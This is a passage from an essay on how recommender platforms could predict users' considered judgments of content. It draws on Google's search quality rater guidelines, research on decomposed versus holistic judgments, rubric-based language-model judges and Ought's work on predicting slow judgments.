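Google already has people score the quality of a web page separately from how well a search result meets the searcher's need. Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) are the manual for these search quality raters, and *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) says there are about 16,000 of them, all on contract. The "Page Quality" score doesn't depend on the search, while "Needs Met" depends on both the search and the result. In one example, somebody asks how many octaves a guitar has and gets a box with the number for a piano, linked to a good page about pianos. The page earns an above-average quality score, but the result "Fails to Meet" the need.

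To judge quality, the rater first works out what the page is for and whether it could do harm. Harmful, deceptive and spammy pages get the lowest rating whatever their other merits. For other pages, the rater considers:

- the effort, originality and skill that went into the main content
- its accuracy, with a higher standard for topics such as health and money
- the title, which Google counts as part of the main content
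- the reputation of the website and of whoever made the content.

The rater notes these observations in a grid, gives one overall rating from Lowest to Highest, and explains it in a comment box. Google tells raters to spend a few minutes examining the content of each page and to choose the lower rating when they hesitate between two. It tells raters who complain that these steps take a long time that it wants their "most informed, thoughtful opinion."

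Leila's four questions about the video overlap heavily with this list. But Google's harm check also covers other people and society, which none of the six questions address. A video that taught Leila how to cheat her neighbours could pass all six, so a platform would need a seventh question about effects on other people.

Google combines the answers using firm rules and the rater's judgment. Raters use the grid to take notes, then decide the overall rating themselves. They may rate a page high or low for a reason the guidelines don't cover. The firm rules apply mostly to bad results. A useless result always fails, however good the page is, and an untrustworthy or inaccurate page can't earn "Highly Meets". A page also fails if its quality is so low that it is unhelpful or harmful, unless the person was clearly searching for that website. A recommender could likewise use firm rules against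 fraud and serious harm, and leave the rest to human judgment or a model trained on it.

The ratings don't directly influence ranking, according to Google's *search quality rater guidelines update* (2023). People could never rate every page on the open web. Google uses the ratings to measure how well its systems work, and improves them using rated examples of helpful and unhelpful results. Rijo describes the ratings as data for both testing and training rankings. A distilled judge would likewise extend people's verdicts on a sample of items to the rest.

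The Needs Met half is harder to transfer because a recommender usually has no search query. Google's raters see the query, the language and country, and sometimes the searcher's city or state. They have to set aside their own opinions and represent people in their country. "Fully Meets" applies only if all or almost all searchers would be completely satisfied. Because raters judge for searchers in general, they would have no reason to score Leila's video differently at noon and at midnight.

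Google has also had to update its questions regularly. In November 2023 it simplified its definitions for Needs Met and added examples of short videos. The 2025 edition of its guidelines has sections on filler and on "scaled content abuse", meaning pages produced in bulk, that were not in the *General Guidelines* (2024). Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA* reports that Google has added effort, originality, skill and accuracy to its public advice for website owners. Honest creators can use this advice to improve their pages, but dishonest ones can also use it to learn what to imitate. A platform that published Leila's six questions would face the same problem.

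### Humour and taste

Suppose the app offers Leila a three-minute comedy sketch about a dentist. The sketch is inaccurate, teaches nothing and makes fun of dentists, so it does badly on most of the questions about the item, even though she might laugh about it for a week.

Google deals with part of this problem by having raters judge each page by its own purpose. Humour, entertainment and artistic expression count as valid purposes, and an encyclopedia page isn't automatically better than a funny one. The accuracy test applies to informational pages. The 2024 edition gives the example of a site where people post photos with mouths drawn on them. Its purpose is humour or art, and raters should treat that as a good reason for the page to exist, even though it may seem pointless at first.

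This keeps the questions from penalising comedy, but it doesn't show whether Leila will find the sketch funny. Splitting that question further is unlikely to help, because people often can't say what makes them laugh. Taste is best left as a single question. The platform can predict the answer from the reactions of people who have laughed at the same things as Leila, as recommenders have long done, and sometimes ask her afterwards whether she enjoyed the sketch. The other questions are then needed only to check for faults such as cruelty or deception.

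### Effects of a whole feed, or of many months

Three videos on false positives might each score 0.8 for what they teach, but if Leila watches all of them, the second and third may teach her nothing new. Short clips cause a similar problem. If the likely alternative to each clip is a slightly worse clip, twenty in a row can all pass the comparison, even if she loses an hour of sleep by watching them all.

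People can judge the whole list for effects that occur within one evening. Google's *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search* describes a side-by-side test in which a rater compares results from the current version of the search engine with results from a proposed improvement. Leila could likewise compare two versions of tonight's feed, and would notice if one was repetitive. Her choice would help the platform choose between two ways of ranking, though it wouldn't give each video a score.

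Over longer periods, a monthly review could help. In the version that Vendrov and Nixon suggest, users see how they divided their time between politics, sports, entertainment and educational content, and set the division they would like. The recommender then steers towards it. A simple way to do this is to add a correction to each item's score:

correction = c × (the share she wants − the share she got)

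If Leila wants 30% of her time to go to educational content and got 10%, and c is 0.5, every educational item gains 0.1. She only has to think about this once a month.

Watching angry political videos for a year might lead Leila to lose a friend, and neither she nor a rater could tell this from any one video or from a summary of her hours. Stray and colleagues list long-term outcomes and the causal effects of recommenders among the field's open problems. A platform could look for such effects by giving randomly chosen groups of users different feeds for several months and comparing how their lives go. The results could inform the weights, but they would come long after the platform had to rank the videos.

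### Goals the user never stated

Leila listed statistics and sleep as goals because they were on her mind when the app asked. She didn't mention her sister, or that she is thinking of changing jobs. If the app used only her list, it would give a photo of her sister's new flat a score of zero for serving a goal.

The easiest fix is to treat a missing goal as missing information. An item that matches nothing on the list could get a neutral 0.5, so that its overall score depends on the other answers. The platform could also guess at goals from what Leila watches, but six videos about changing careers might reflect a serious plan or a bad week at work, so it could ask her whether the guess is right and use it only if she agrees. Asking why she was glad to have seen a particular item would bring up other goals she never thought to list.

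A platform may also have reason not to serve a user's stated goal. Stray and colleagues consider a user who wants to see dieting videos but seems, from other evidence, to have an eating disorder. They ask whether it would be reasonable, or even obligatory, to go against her wish if research shows that such videos harm people in her position. Answering the six questions would show that the videos serve a goal she holds but are worse for her than the alternative. It wouldn't settle whether to recommend them. A platform should probably override people's wishes only in a few kinds of cases, written down in advance with advice from clinicians. Users could then at least see which wishes the platform might refuse.

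### What a rater would have to see

To answer the two questions about Leila, a rater would need to know her goals, the time, what she has watched, when she usually stops, and perhaps why the subject interests her. If she is waiting for a biopsy result, a midnight video about false positives could comfort her or keep her awake, so knowing about the biopsy might matter more than anything else. But she would hardly want a stranger to read about it. Removing her name would give only limited protection, because a detailed viewing history can identify a person.

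The best fix is to divide the questions by whether they require private information. Strangers can answer the four about the video, which don't. A language model can answer the two about Leila, either on servers that already hold her data or on her own phone, and she can correct a few of its answers. Training examples could come from raters who practise on made-up users and from volunteers who answer for their own feeds. However, made-up users might lack details like a biopsy, and volunteers may differ from people who don't volunteer.

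Iterated amplification adds a privacy risk because it trains on transcripts. If the human expert asks whether Leila is waiting for a medical result, the question and answer go into the training data. A platform could reduce this risk by keeping transcripts about each user on that user's devices, or by training only on transcripts from volunteers.

Some objections remain even if other people can't read the data. Stray and colleagues point out that a platform might help someone by detecting a disease early, but that privacy is a reason not to try. The app could follow that principle with Leila and judge the video as it would for anyone who wants to learn statistics and sleep earlier. It would then miss the biopsy and sometimes misjudge what is good for her. She could decide whether to tell it more.

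## Do judgments built from subquestions come out better than a single rating?

Instead of asking the six subquestions about Leila's video, a platform could ask for a single rating, from 0 to 1, of how good the video would be for her at 23:40. A single rating takes less work, so splitting the question is worthwhile only if it makes the answer more accurate. Psychologists have compared split and single judgments since at least the 1970s, and AI researchers have recently run similar comparisons with language models. Splitting improved some judgments and worsened others, and much of the difference comes from how errors combine.

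### How errors combine

Suppose each of the six subanswers is typically off by 0.2, as a single overall rating would be. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel when the platform averages the answers, and the average is typically off by 0.2/√6, or about 0.08, which is 41% of the error of one answer. The errors cancel less if one answer counts for much more than the others. With the learned weights from Leila's example, the comparison with the likely alternative has half of the total weight, and the typical error of the average is 55% of the error of one answer.

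When every answer must be right, errors accumulate instead, as they did in the 2018 toy problems. If six independent yes-or-no answers are each right 90% of the time, all six are right only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). A feed that shows a video only if it passes all six checks would reject almost half of the videos that deserve to pass. Ranking by the lowest of six scores has a similar weakness, because one mistaken low score is enough to give a good video a low rank.

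Errors are rarely independent when the same judge answers every question. A rater who likes the presenter's calm voice may score accuracy, teaching and honesty all too high, which psychologists call a halo effect. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then for n answers:

error of the average = error of one answer × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ at 0.5, six answers reduce the error to 76% of its original size, and sixty would reduce it only to 71%. Shared errors do less damage to the all-or-nothing rule. If the six answers are always all right or all wrong, the overall judgment is right 90% of the time, but five of the questions are redundant.

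Averaging doesn't cancel mistakes in choosing the subquestions. Suppose the list leaves out the biopsy result that Leila may be waiting for, and the biopsy changes the right answer by 0.2. The average is then typically off by √(0.08² + 0.2²), or about 0.22. That is slightly worse than a single rating from someone who took the biopsy into account.

The weights can also be wrong, as in the hospital investigation, or missing. If nobody has set them, a language model acting as judge has to make the trade-off itself, and *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) warns that it may leave no record of doing so. The paper also applied explicit rules to human scores. The results disagreed with the human verdict in 0.9% of pairs where one response was at least as good on every criterion, and in 3.9% of pairs where a rule had to settle a trade-off.

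### Estimating quantities

The classic experiments asked people to estimate quantities that could be looked up afterwards. For *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) randomly split 151 students in half. One half estimated up to five quantities directly, such as how many students dropped out of American high schools in 1969. The other half estimated the parts: the population, the percentage at school, the percentage of those in high school, and the percentage of those who dropped out. The researchers then multiplied the parts together. They measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, so if the true value is 10, estimates of 2 and 50 are both off by a factor of 5.

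The split estimates were significantly better in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in only one. Splitting helped most with quantities the students knew little about. In one group, the median direct estimate of American tobacco production was off by a factor of 103, and the median split estimate by a factor of 2.1. In two other groups, the factor for the same problem fell from 18.0 to 7.4 and from 9.0 to 5.7. Splitting hardly changed the estimates of how many families lived in the United States, which were already close.

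The researchers wrote the subquestions in this experiment. They also ran a trial with two problems, in which 11 students made up their own subquestions and 11 others used ready-made ones. The first group did worse on both problems, though the differences were not significant. If that pattern is real, it is a concern for iterated amplification, which relies on the human expert to think of good subquestions.

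Later work found that splitting a question can also make estimates worse. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities from 280 people. Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six largest quantities. For the number of car accidents in the United States each year, it reduced the typical error from a factor of 93 to 1.9. But splitting worsened the estimates for three of the four smaller quantities. For the number of Argentines who immigrate to the United States each year, the typical error grew from a factor of 4.9 to 47.

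People disagreed about each part of the immigration problem as much as they did about the total, so they gained nothing by splitting it, and multiplying the parts compounded their errors. For example, two estimates that are each 20% too high give a product that is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). MacGregor and Armstrong recommend splitting a question when it is hard, its parts are easier, and the errors in the parts don't tend in the same direction.

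Some of Leila's six subquestions meet these conditions better than others. Checking a video's twelve claims one at a time is easier than guessing how accurate the whole video is. But deciding whether the video is better for her than an earlier night may be as hard as the main question. The largest gains in these experiments came from quantities in the millions, for which people have little intuition. Rating a video between 0 and 1 doesn't pose that difficulty, so gains that large are unlikely.

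### Structured interviews

Job interviews are closer to the problem of recommending content, because an interviewer has to combine many impressions of a person into one verdict and finds out only later how good it was.

In 1956 Daniel Kahneman, then serving in the Israeli Army, noticed that interviewers' overall ratings of recruits poorly predicted how the recruits would do. He had the interviewers score six traits separately, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than an intuitive judgment from an unstructured interview. An intuitive judgment was useful too if the interviewer made it after scoring the traits, and combining it with the average worked best.

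Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, turn this experience into a procedure for business decisions, the Mediating Assessments Protocol. The decision-makers choose a handful of attributes in advance and score each one using only the facts that bear on it. They don't discuss the overall decision until they have all the scores, unless they discover something that settles the matter, such as accounting fraud. They then make an overall judgment with the scores in front of them. The protocol doesn't use fixed weights, because they leave no room for intuition or for criteria that affect each other.

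Scoring each attribute separately guards against correlated errors. For example, an investor impressed by a product demonstration should not give the management team a higher score because of it. A platform could similarly give each subquestion to a different rater, or to a language model in a separate call. Separate calls would stop one answer from influencing the next, but copies of the same model would still share its blind spots.

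Kahneman and his co-authors had no measurements of how well the protocol works. A venture capital firm that adopted it told them it had led to better decisions on several investments, but they expected that measuring the effects would take years. There is much more evidence on structured interviews. *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994) pooled 245 results covering 86,311 people and found that an interview's accuracy depends partly on whether it is structured. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) put the average correlation with job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, an employer choosing between two random applicants would pick the better worker about 64% of the time with structured interviews and 56%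 of the time with unstructured ones.

The correlations vary widely around these averages. In about one setting in ten, the correlation for structured interviews falls below 0.18, which is no better than the average for unstructured interviews. Structured interviewers also work from prepared questions about the job and use scales with defined points, so some of the improvement may come from the questions and scales rather than from giving separate scores. A platform that split its question into subquestions but kept vague scales might gain much less.

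### Language models and tasks with checkable answers

AI developers increasingly use language models to judge the output of other models. The judge can give each answer one overall rating, or it can score the answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric. A checklist is a rubric of yes-or-no questions.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, had a model write a separate checklist for each of 130,000 user instructions. The model looked at draft answers of varying quality, listed the ways an answer could fail, and gave each item a weight. A large language model then scored pairs of answers on every item, and a smaller model learned to write answers like the higher-scoring one in each pair. For comparison, the researchers trained the smaller model on overall scores from the same large model, using a nearly identical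 prompt. A second comparison used scores from Skywork, a reward model built to give each answer a single score that reflects people's preferences.

| Test of the smaller model | Before training | Trained on overall marks | Trained on checklists | Trained on the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InFoBench (requirements met) | 78.1 | 76.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 |
| FollowBench (answers that meet every requirement) | 71.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 | 69.5 |
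| AlpacaEval (wins in general conversation) | 33.5 | 28.8 | 36.2 | 44.8 |

The checklists beat overall marks from the same judge on all three tests. This is close to the comparison a platform would want to make, although the checklist scores also drew on small programs that checked requirements such as whether a text contained a certain word. Without the programs, the FollowBench score was 73.8, still higher than with overall marks. But InFoBench and FollowBench measure whether an answer meets a list of requirements, so they favour a model trained on such lists. The reward model did much better than the checklists in general conversation.

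In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric of usually seven or eight items. On a set of 1,000 medical conversations, a model trained with single ratings from 1 to 10 scored 23.9%. A model trained with rubrics scored 32.0%, and one whose rubrics were based on good reference answers scored 35.9%. When the judge saw a reference answer but no rubric, the trained model scored 31.7%, so a reference answer alone helped about as much as a rubric. The test conversations were also graded with rubrics, written by physicians, which gives rubric-trained models an advantage. However, rubrics also improved results by up to 7% relative to single ratings on a multiple-choice science test, where answers are either right or wrong.

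In this work, the best results came from a judge that read the whole rubric and then gave a single mark. A weighted sum of separate verdicts did less well, which fits Kahneman's finding that an overall verdict is useful if it comes last. A fixed list of generic criteria did poorly because it missed what mattered in each case. The six subquestions about Leila's video are a list of this kind. A platform might do better if a model added a few questions for each video, such as whether a lesson on test results explains how rare the disease has to be.

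Other researchers have found that splitting can make judges less accurate even when the answer is checkable. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) tested how accurately language models decided whether a reference text supported an answer. The models judged the answer either as a whole or claim by claim, with otherwise matched prompts. On one dataset, judging the whole answer was more accurate for all four models, by 7.25 to 15.5 points. On a second, it was ahead by 1.75 to 7 points. On a third, splitting was at least as accurate for every model and significantly better for two.

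Some failures come from how the answers are combined. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), scoring separate criteria brought a model's marks closer to human marks on an essay task with a complicated rubric, but not consistently on other tasks. On judging how well a text followed instructions, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.536 with one overall rubric and 0.167 with separate criteria. The paper combines criteria in a way that is highly sensitive to disagreement on any one of them, much like the rule that all six answers must be right.

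Asking about the criteria one at a time may also be unnecessary. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares judges that see one criterion per call with judges that see the whole rubric, and finds a clear difference in accuracy for only four combinations of judge and dataset. Sometimes it is best to split only the difficult cases. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge each case ten times without a checklist, and added a checklist only when a model's verdicts varied. This selective use made a significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of model and checklist type when the models chose between two answers, and in none of the 48 when they scored answers from 1 to 5.

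### Matters of taste

Judgments of comedy, style and originality are harder to test because the only standard is what people say they prefer. Splitting "Is it good?" into "Is it original?" and "Is it clear?" doesn't remove this problem, because both subquestions are also matters of taste. Language models agree with people more on criteria that involve facts. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), models matched the majority of human judges in 78–84% of cases on whether an output addressed the requirements, but in only 50–66% on whether its execution was clear. *Beyond One Path* (2026) compares a model's scores for creative problem-solving with those of two people, and they agreed least on originality.

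Viswanathan and colleagues also tested whether their checklists could predict which of two answers people had preferred. On difficult chat examples, the checklist scores matched people's preference 80.7% of the time and the Skywork reward model 89.9%. A reward model's scores can reflect qualities that people respond to but wouldn't think to list. They can also reflect irrelevant ones, such as length, and they come with no explanation that people can read. A prediction about a comedy sketch based on what Leila has laughed at before has the same strengths and weaknesses.

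Choosing criteria to fit people's preferences helps a little. In *PReMISE* (2026), researchers at Amazon selected rubric items by how well they predicted human choices, and the judge's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.6%. Rewording the criteria without human data may not help. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clearer rubrics made language-model judges agree more often with each other, but not with people. If a platform rewrote a subquestion and its judges then agreed more often, it could easily mistake their shared errors for progress.

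Asking separate questions doesn't guarantee more agreement. In one control in *JudgeProfile* (2026), language models agreed 76.7% of the time on which of two responses was better overall, and 76.5% of the time on 87 separate attributes of the responses.

### Judgments of value without an answer key

Judging whether a video is good for Leila on reflection involves both sorts of question. The evidence gives decent support for judging the factual parts separately, such as accuracy and whether the title is honest, as long as those parts are easier to judge. It gives little reason to break her taste or priorities into smaller questions. The interview studies and *Rubrics as Rewards* also support letting a person or model read the subanswers and give an overall verdict, rather than combining them with a fixed formula.

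None of these studies measured considered judgments, though, and without an answer key it is hard even to tell whether splitting the question has worked. Furuhashi and colleagues found that many checklist items with little relation to human scores were close to criteria that people had written themselves. Either these items were unimportant, or people scored the answers inconsistently. Human judges agreed with each other more than 90% of the time in the dataset where checklists sometimes helped. In the dataset where checklists made no measurable difference, the experts' scores correlated at only 0.35 for easy tasks and 0.52 for hard ones. The datasets also differed in other ways, but an improvement is harder to detect when the human verdicts are unreliable.

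Research on job interviews shows that an imperfect standard can still be useful. Measures of job performance are unreliable too, and Sackett and colleagues allow for this in their estimates. The usual correction is:

corrected correlation = observed correlation/√(reliability of the standard)

A platform could use Leila's next-morning verdicts as its standard. If judgments made before she watched correlated at 0.4 with her verdicts, and the verdicts had a reliability of 0.64, the corrected correlation would be 0.4 divided by the square root of 0.64, or 0.5. The correction removes the effect of random changes of mind, but not of a lasting bias, such as a tendency to regret anything watched after midnight.

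The subquestions could also change the verdict they are meant to predict. If the app asks Leila about sleep before it asks what she thought of the video, she may give sleep more weight. That might be the reflection the method is supposed to produce, or it might be the influence of whoever wrote the subquestions. An almanac can show which estimate of car accidents is better, but which judgment of the video is better depends on which of Leila's answers the platform counts as the real one.

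A platform could limit this problem by not showing the subquestions to the users whose verdicts serve as the standard. Some raters would give each recommendation a single overall rating, while others would answer six subquestions about the same recommendations before giving an overall rating. The users would give their own verdicts a day and a month later. If the ratings that followed subquestions predicted those verdicts better, the improvement could not be due to the subquestions teaching users what to care about.

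## Can a fast model predict slow, considered judgments?

A considered judgment may take a day or a month, which is too long for ranking a feed, and even the amplified substitute is too slow. The system in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) interviews people about the feed they want and then uses GPT-5 to rate posts accordingly, and the rating alone takes several minutes. The paper notes that a platform could rate posts in the background at a higher cost, and describes training smaller models on users' preferences as promising.

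The ranker would therefore use only predictions from the distilled judge, the fast model that learns to copy the slow process. Anything the distilled judge fails to learn can't improve the feed, however carefully people answered the subquestions. The judge also has to make nearly all its predictions about cases outside its training data, because new videos and new users arrive all the time. It might predict well for a new video if it has fifty of Leila's earlier verdicts, but still be useless for someone who installed the app this morning.

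Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* treats predicting slow judgments as a simplified test of distillation. The two tasks are similar in the first round of amplification, when the assistants add little. Ought and researchers at Oxford ran an experiment on predicting slow judgments, and it is still the closest thing to a test of the distilled judge.

### Puzzles and political claims

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) asked more than 800 people how likely various statements were to be true, collecting about 25,000 judgments. Some statements were estimation puzzles, such as that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, or that the population of Moscow times the angle between a clock's hands at 1:45 is below 15 million. Participants had to work these out without looking anything up. The other statements were claims by American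 politicians and journalists that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated, and participants could search the web when judging them.

Each participant gave a fast, a medium and a slow answer to each question. On a puzzle, they had 15 seconds for the fast answer, another 60 to revise it, and another 180 to revise it again. On a political claim, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. A slow answer could take up to about four minutes in total on a puzzle and eight on a claim.

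The algorithms had to predict a particular person's slow answer to a particular question, whether or not that answer was correct. Predictions were scored by mean squared error. A prediction of 0.5 when the person says 0.9, for example, has a squared error of 0.16. To imitate a platform with many quick reactions and few careful verdicts, the researchers hid most of the slow answers from the training data. Light masking kept the slow answers for 10% of person-question pairs, and heavy masking kept them for 3%.

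| Method | Puzzles: no masking | Puzzles: light | Puzzles: heavy | Claims: no masking | Claims: light | Claims: heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on everyone's answers to the same question | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Matrix factorization, a standard recommender method | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Neural network that learns a profile of each person and question | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 |
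| Average answer, given the truth | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

Without masking, the best method without access to the true answers had a mean squared error of 0.098 on puzzles and 0.123 on political claims, compared with 0.138 and 0.137 for always guessing 50%. Its root-mean-square error was 0.31 on puzzles and 0.35 on political claims, compared with 0.37 on both for always guessing 50%.

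Hiding 97% of the slow answers raised the lowest error only to 0.112 on puzzles and 0.127 on claims. These increases erased about a third of the gain over guessing in both tasks, because that gain was small to begin with. Collecting so few slow answers may still be worthwhile when each one costs many times as much as a fast answer.

The regression method ignored the wording of the question and the identity of the person. It pooled everyone's answers to the same question, so it couldn't predict answers to a question that nobody had answered. The researchers also drew the test cases at random from the whole dataset, and the same people and questions appeared in training. The errors in the table therefore can't show how well the methods would do on new people or new questions, which is what matters for a feed.

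Evans and colleagues also gave a model the correct answers. When it predicted that everyone would be fully confident of the truth, its errors were 0.216 and 0.242, much worse than guessing 50%. When it predicted people's average answer to true or to false statements, the errors fell to 0.111 and 0.112. This beat every other method on political claims, so a model with more factual knowledge should predict people better. But most of the error remained. A judge with exact information about the accuracy of Leila's video would still have to learn what she thinks of it.

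### Fast answers as training data for slow ones

Fast answers are useful because platforms already have vast numbers of them and because they often agree with slow ones. Evans and colleagues give the example of a recorded lecture. A student will reject an inaudible lecture within seconds and would still reject it after an hour's thought, but the fast and slow verdicts differ when a lecture is full of mistakes that only careful checking would reveal.

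A model could therefore learn the fast verdict from millions of examples, and the typical change of mind from a few thousand:

predicted slow verdict = predicted fast verdict + predicted change

Suppose people rate videos with sensational titles 0.8 at first and 0.5 the next day, and rate plain lessons 0.7 both times. A model trained only on the first ratings would rank the sensational videos above the lessons, however much data the platform collected. A modest number of next-day ratings could train the model to subtract 0.3 from its predicted ratings for sensational videos.

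Evans's *Predicting Slow Judgment* reports an earlier pilot in which models did better when the researchers spent a fixed budget on a mix of quick and slow answers than when they spent it mostly on the quickest ones. When people's answers to each question were averaged, their quickest answers were right on 59% of puzzles and their slowest on 79%, compared with a base rate of 51%. On political claims, the figures were 56% and 65%, compared with a base rate of 52%. However, the models had to predict the correct answer or the fact-checkers' verdict, rather than anyone's own slow judgment.

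Extra time did not always improve people's answers. On political claims, participants' confidence grew faster than their accuracy, so their squared error tended to rise. A judge that copies people's slow answers would also copy this overconfidence.

Production systems can already learn from very rare labels. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranker at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. The app shows a one-question survey on about 0.5% of video views, and people respond to fewer than 2% of those surveys, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. To keep clicks and watch time from outweighing the survey answers, the engineers gave the answers a separate set of parameters in the model. Satisfaction measures improved in live experiments. But users answer while the video is still on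 the screen, sometimes after seven seconds, so these are fast judgments. The same technique could work for slow, considered judgments if a platform had enough of them.

### What went wrong with the data

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good test of the idea. Slow answers were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than they had hoped, so a model that predicted the fast answer was already close to the slow one. In the pilot, only 5% to 13% of answers crossed 50% at each stage, and participants mostly used far less time than they were allowed. The researchers recommend tasks that need more thought and research, and where each bit of extra work keeps improving the answer slightly.

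The researchers also couldn't distinguish differences between people from noise. Half of the participants in each task answered five questions or fewer. When the researchers ranked people by accuracy on one half of their answers and then checked the other half, they could not rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally good. Methods that look for similar people therefore had little signal to use. The researchers suggest collecting more answers per person, adding practice questions, and asking for replies that contain more information than a probability. Viewers differ in what they want as well as in what they know, so the differences between people may be larger in recommendation. But a platform that collected five considered verdicts from each user would have the same difficulty detecting them.

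Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the language models of the time to learn much from the wording. The researchers tried several models and found it hard to keep them from overfitting, or memorizing the examples instead of learning the pattern.

In a third task, which was closer to recommendation, the researchers asked scientists to judge how useful machine-learning papers were for their own research, rather than whether a conference should accept them. Two careful readers can disagree about this without either being wrong. As Ought explains, predicting the answer requires understanding both the paper and the reader, who may prefer detailed proofs or an explanation in words. Too few volunteers took part to give a result, though the researchers thought some version of the task would be worth running.

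The data from the two completed tasks are public in the code repository *Predicting Slow Judgments*, so anyone could repeat the test with a current language model. The puzzles would be the fairer test, because a current model has probably been trained on PolitiFact's verdicts.

### Models that can read the item and the user

The best methods of 2018 represented a question only by the answers people had given to it. A language model can read the transcript of a video nobody has watched yet and a written description of a potential viewer.

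Companies have started to produce such descriptions. The system in *Textual User Taste* (2026) writes a profile of each user from listening behaviour, with separate fields for lasting tastes and daily rhythms. Users can add a note, such as "more jazz", which the system keeps separate from the behaviour so that it can distinguish what they asked for from what it inferred. Leila could add a note saying that she wants to sleep earlier.

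*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) surveyed thousands of people on a video platform about interests that a language model had inferred from their viewing. More than 80% said the labels summarized their watch history very or extremely closely, and 71% said they were strongly interested in more videos on the same topics. This is good evidence that the labels describe what people watch, but the man with the celebrity trial video might also recognize himself in such a label and still wish he watched something else.

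Fabbri, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a model could predict a listener's own opinion of an episode from a profile. GPT-4.1 read a profile based on 90 days of listening on Spotify and information about an episode, then decided whether the two matched. The researchers compared its decisions with 277 ratings from 47 listeners, who could read about each episode and play part of it.

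The model's AUC was 0.64. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random good case above a random bad one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simpler method that measured the similarity of the two texts scored 0.49. When the model chose between two lists of episodes, it agreed with the listener in 31 of 47 cases. It had no training on listeners' ratings, so both the listeners and the episodes were new to it.

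The model also overrated episodes. In 17% of cases, it rated an episode as a match when the listener did not. A ranker would move these episodes to the top of the feed. Listeners said their ratings also depended on the host, the tone and whether they knew the show, much of which a summary of their interests would miss.

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) reports a study close to the abandoned third task, with worse results. The team built a research assistant that infers a profile from papers a researcher has chosen and writes reports tailored to that profile. In 90-minute interviews, 21 computer scientists rated statements in their profiles, the tool's suggestions for tailoring a report, and the reports themselves, and explained their reasons aloud. They were satisfied with 73% of what they saw.

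Balepur and colleagues then gave four language models the same information the users had, along with six examples, and asked them to predict which outputs each user liked. The test contained two liked outputs for every disliked one, so always answering "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the models did significantly better than that. The test was hard by design, since one of the two liked outputs closely resembled the disliked one in style. The researchers also used the models without further training, and suggest that a model trained on more data might succeed.

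### Why the judge needs real verdicts

Netflix researchers Ziabari, Chan and colleagues (2026) have a plausible explanation for these weak results. In *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment*, they gave a language model people's viewing histories and rows of recommended titles. For each row, the model had to explain why the person would play something and why the person would skip the row. In 960 of 1,246 cases, both explanations were free of factual errors. In nearly all of these pairs, the explanations differed on how to resolve a trade-off, such as whether to rely on recent viewing or long-term taste.

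A model would have the same problem with Leila. It could argue that she will be glad she watched the statistics video because she wants to learn the subject, or that she will regret it because she wants to sleep. Both arguments fit her profile, and we can learn which is usually right only from her own verdicts.

The Netflix researchers then trained the model on pairs of explanations, marking the one that matched what the person had done. The trained model scored 32% higher than the untrained one on a measure that counts plays and skips equally, and it matched a production system that relies on hand-made features. This is encouraging for distillation because it shows that a model that reads text can learn to settle such trade-offs. But this model learned from plays and skips, so it settles them according to how people behave. A distilled judge would need the same training with considered verdicts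 instead.

Training on human verdicts also makes a model a less lenient judge. *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a language model that checks whether another model has inferred a user's interests correctly. Before training on human judgments, it agreed with human annotators 67.8% of the time, and they had rejected about a third of the interests it approved. After training, agreement rose to 76.9% and that share fell to a fifth. The annotators were judging other people's interests, so the users might have disagreed with them.

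The trained model can be small. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a study in which 4,500 people wrote their own opinion on a public question and then rated a summary of other people's opinions. The researchers trained DeBERTa, a language model far smaller than a chatbot, on such ratings and report that it made judging cheaper and more reliable. Writing an opinion first takes a little reflection, so these ratings are a little closer to considered judgments than quick survey answers are.

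### New users and new kinds of item

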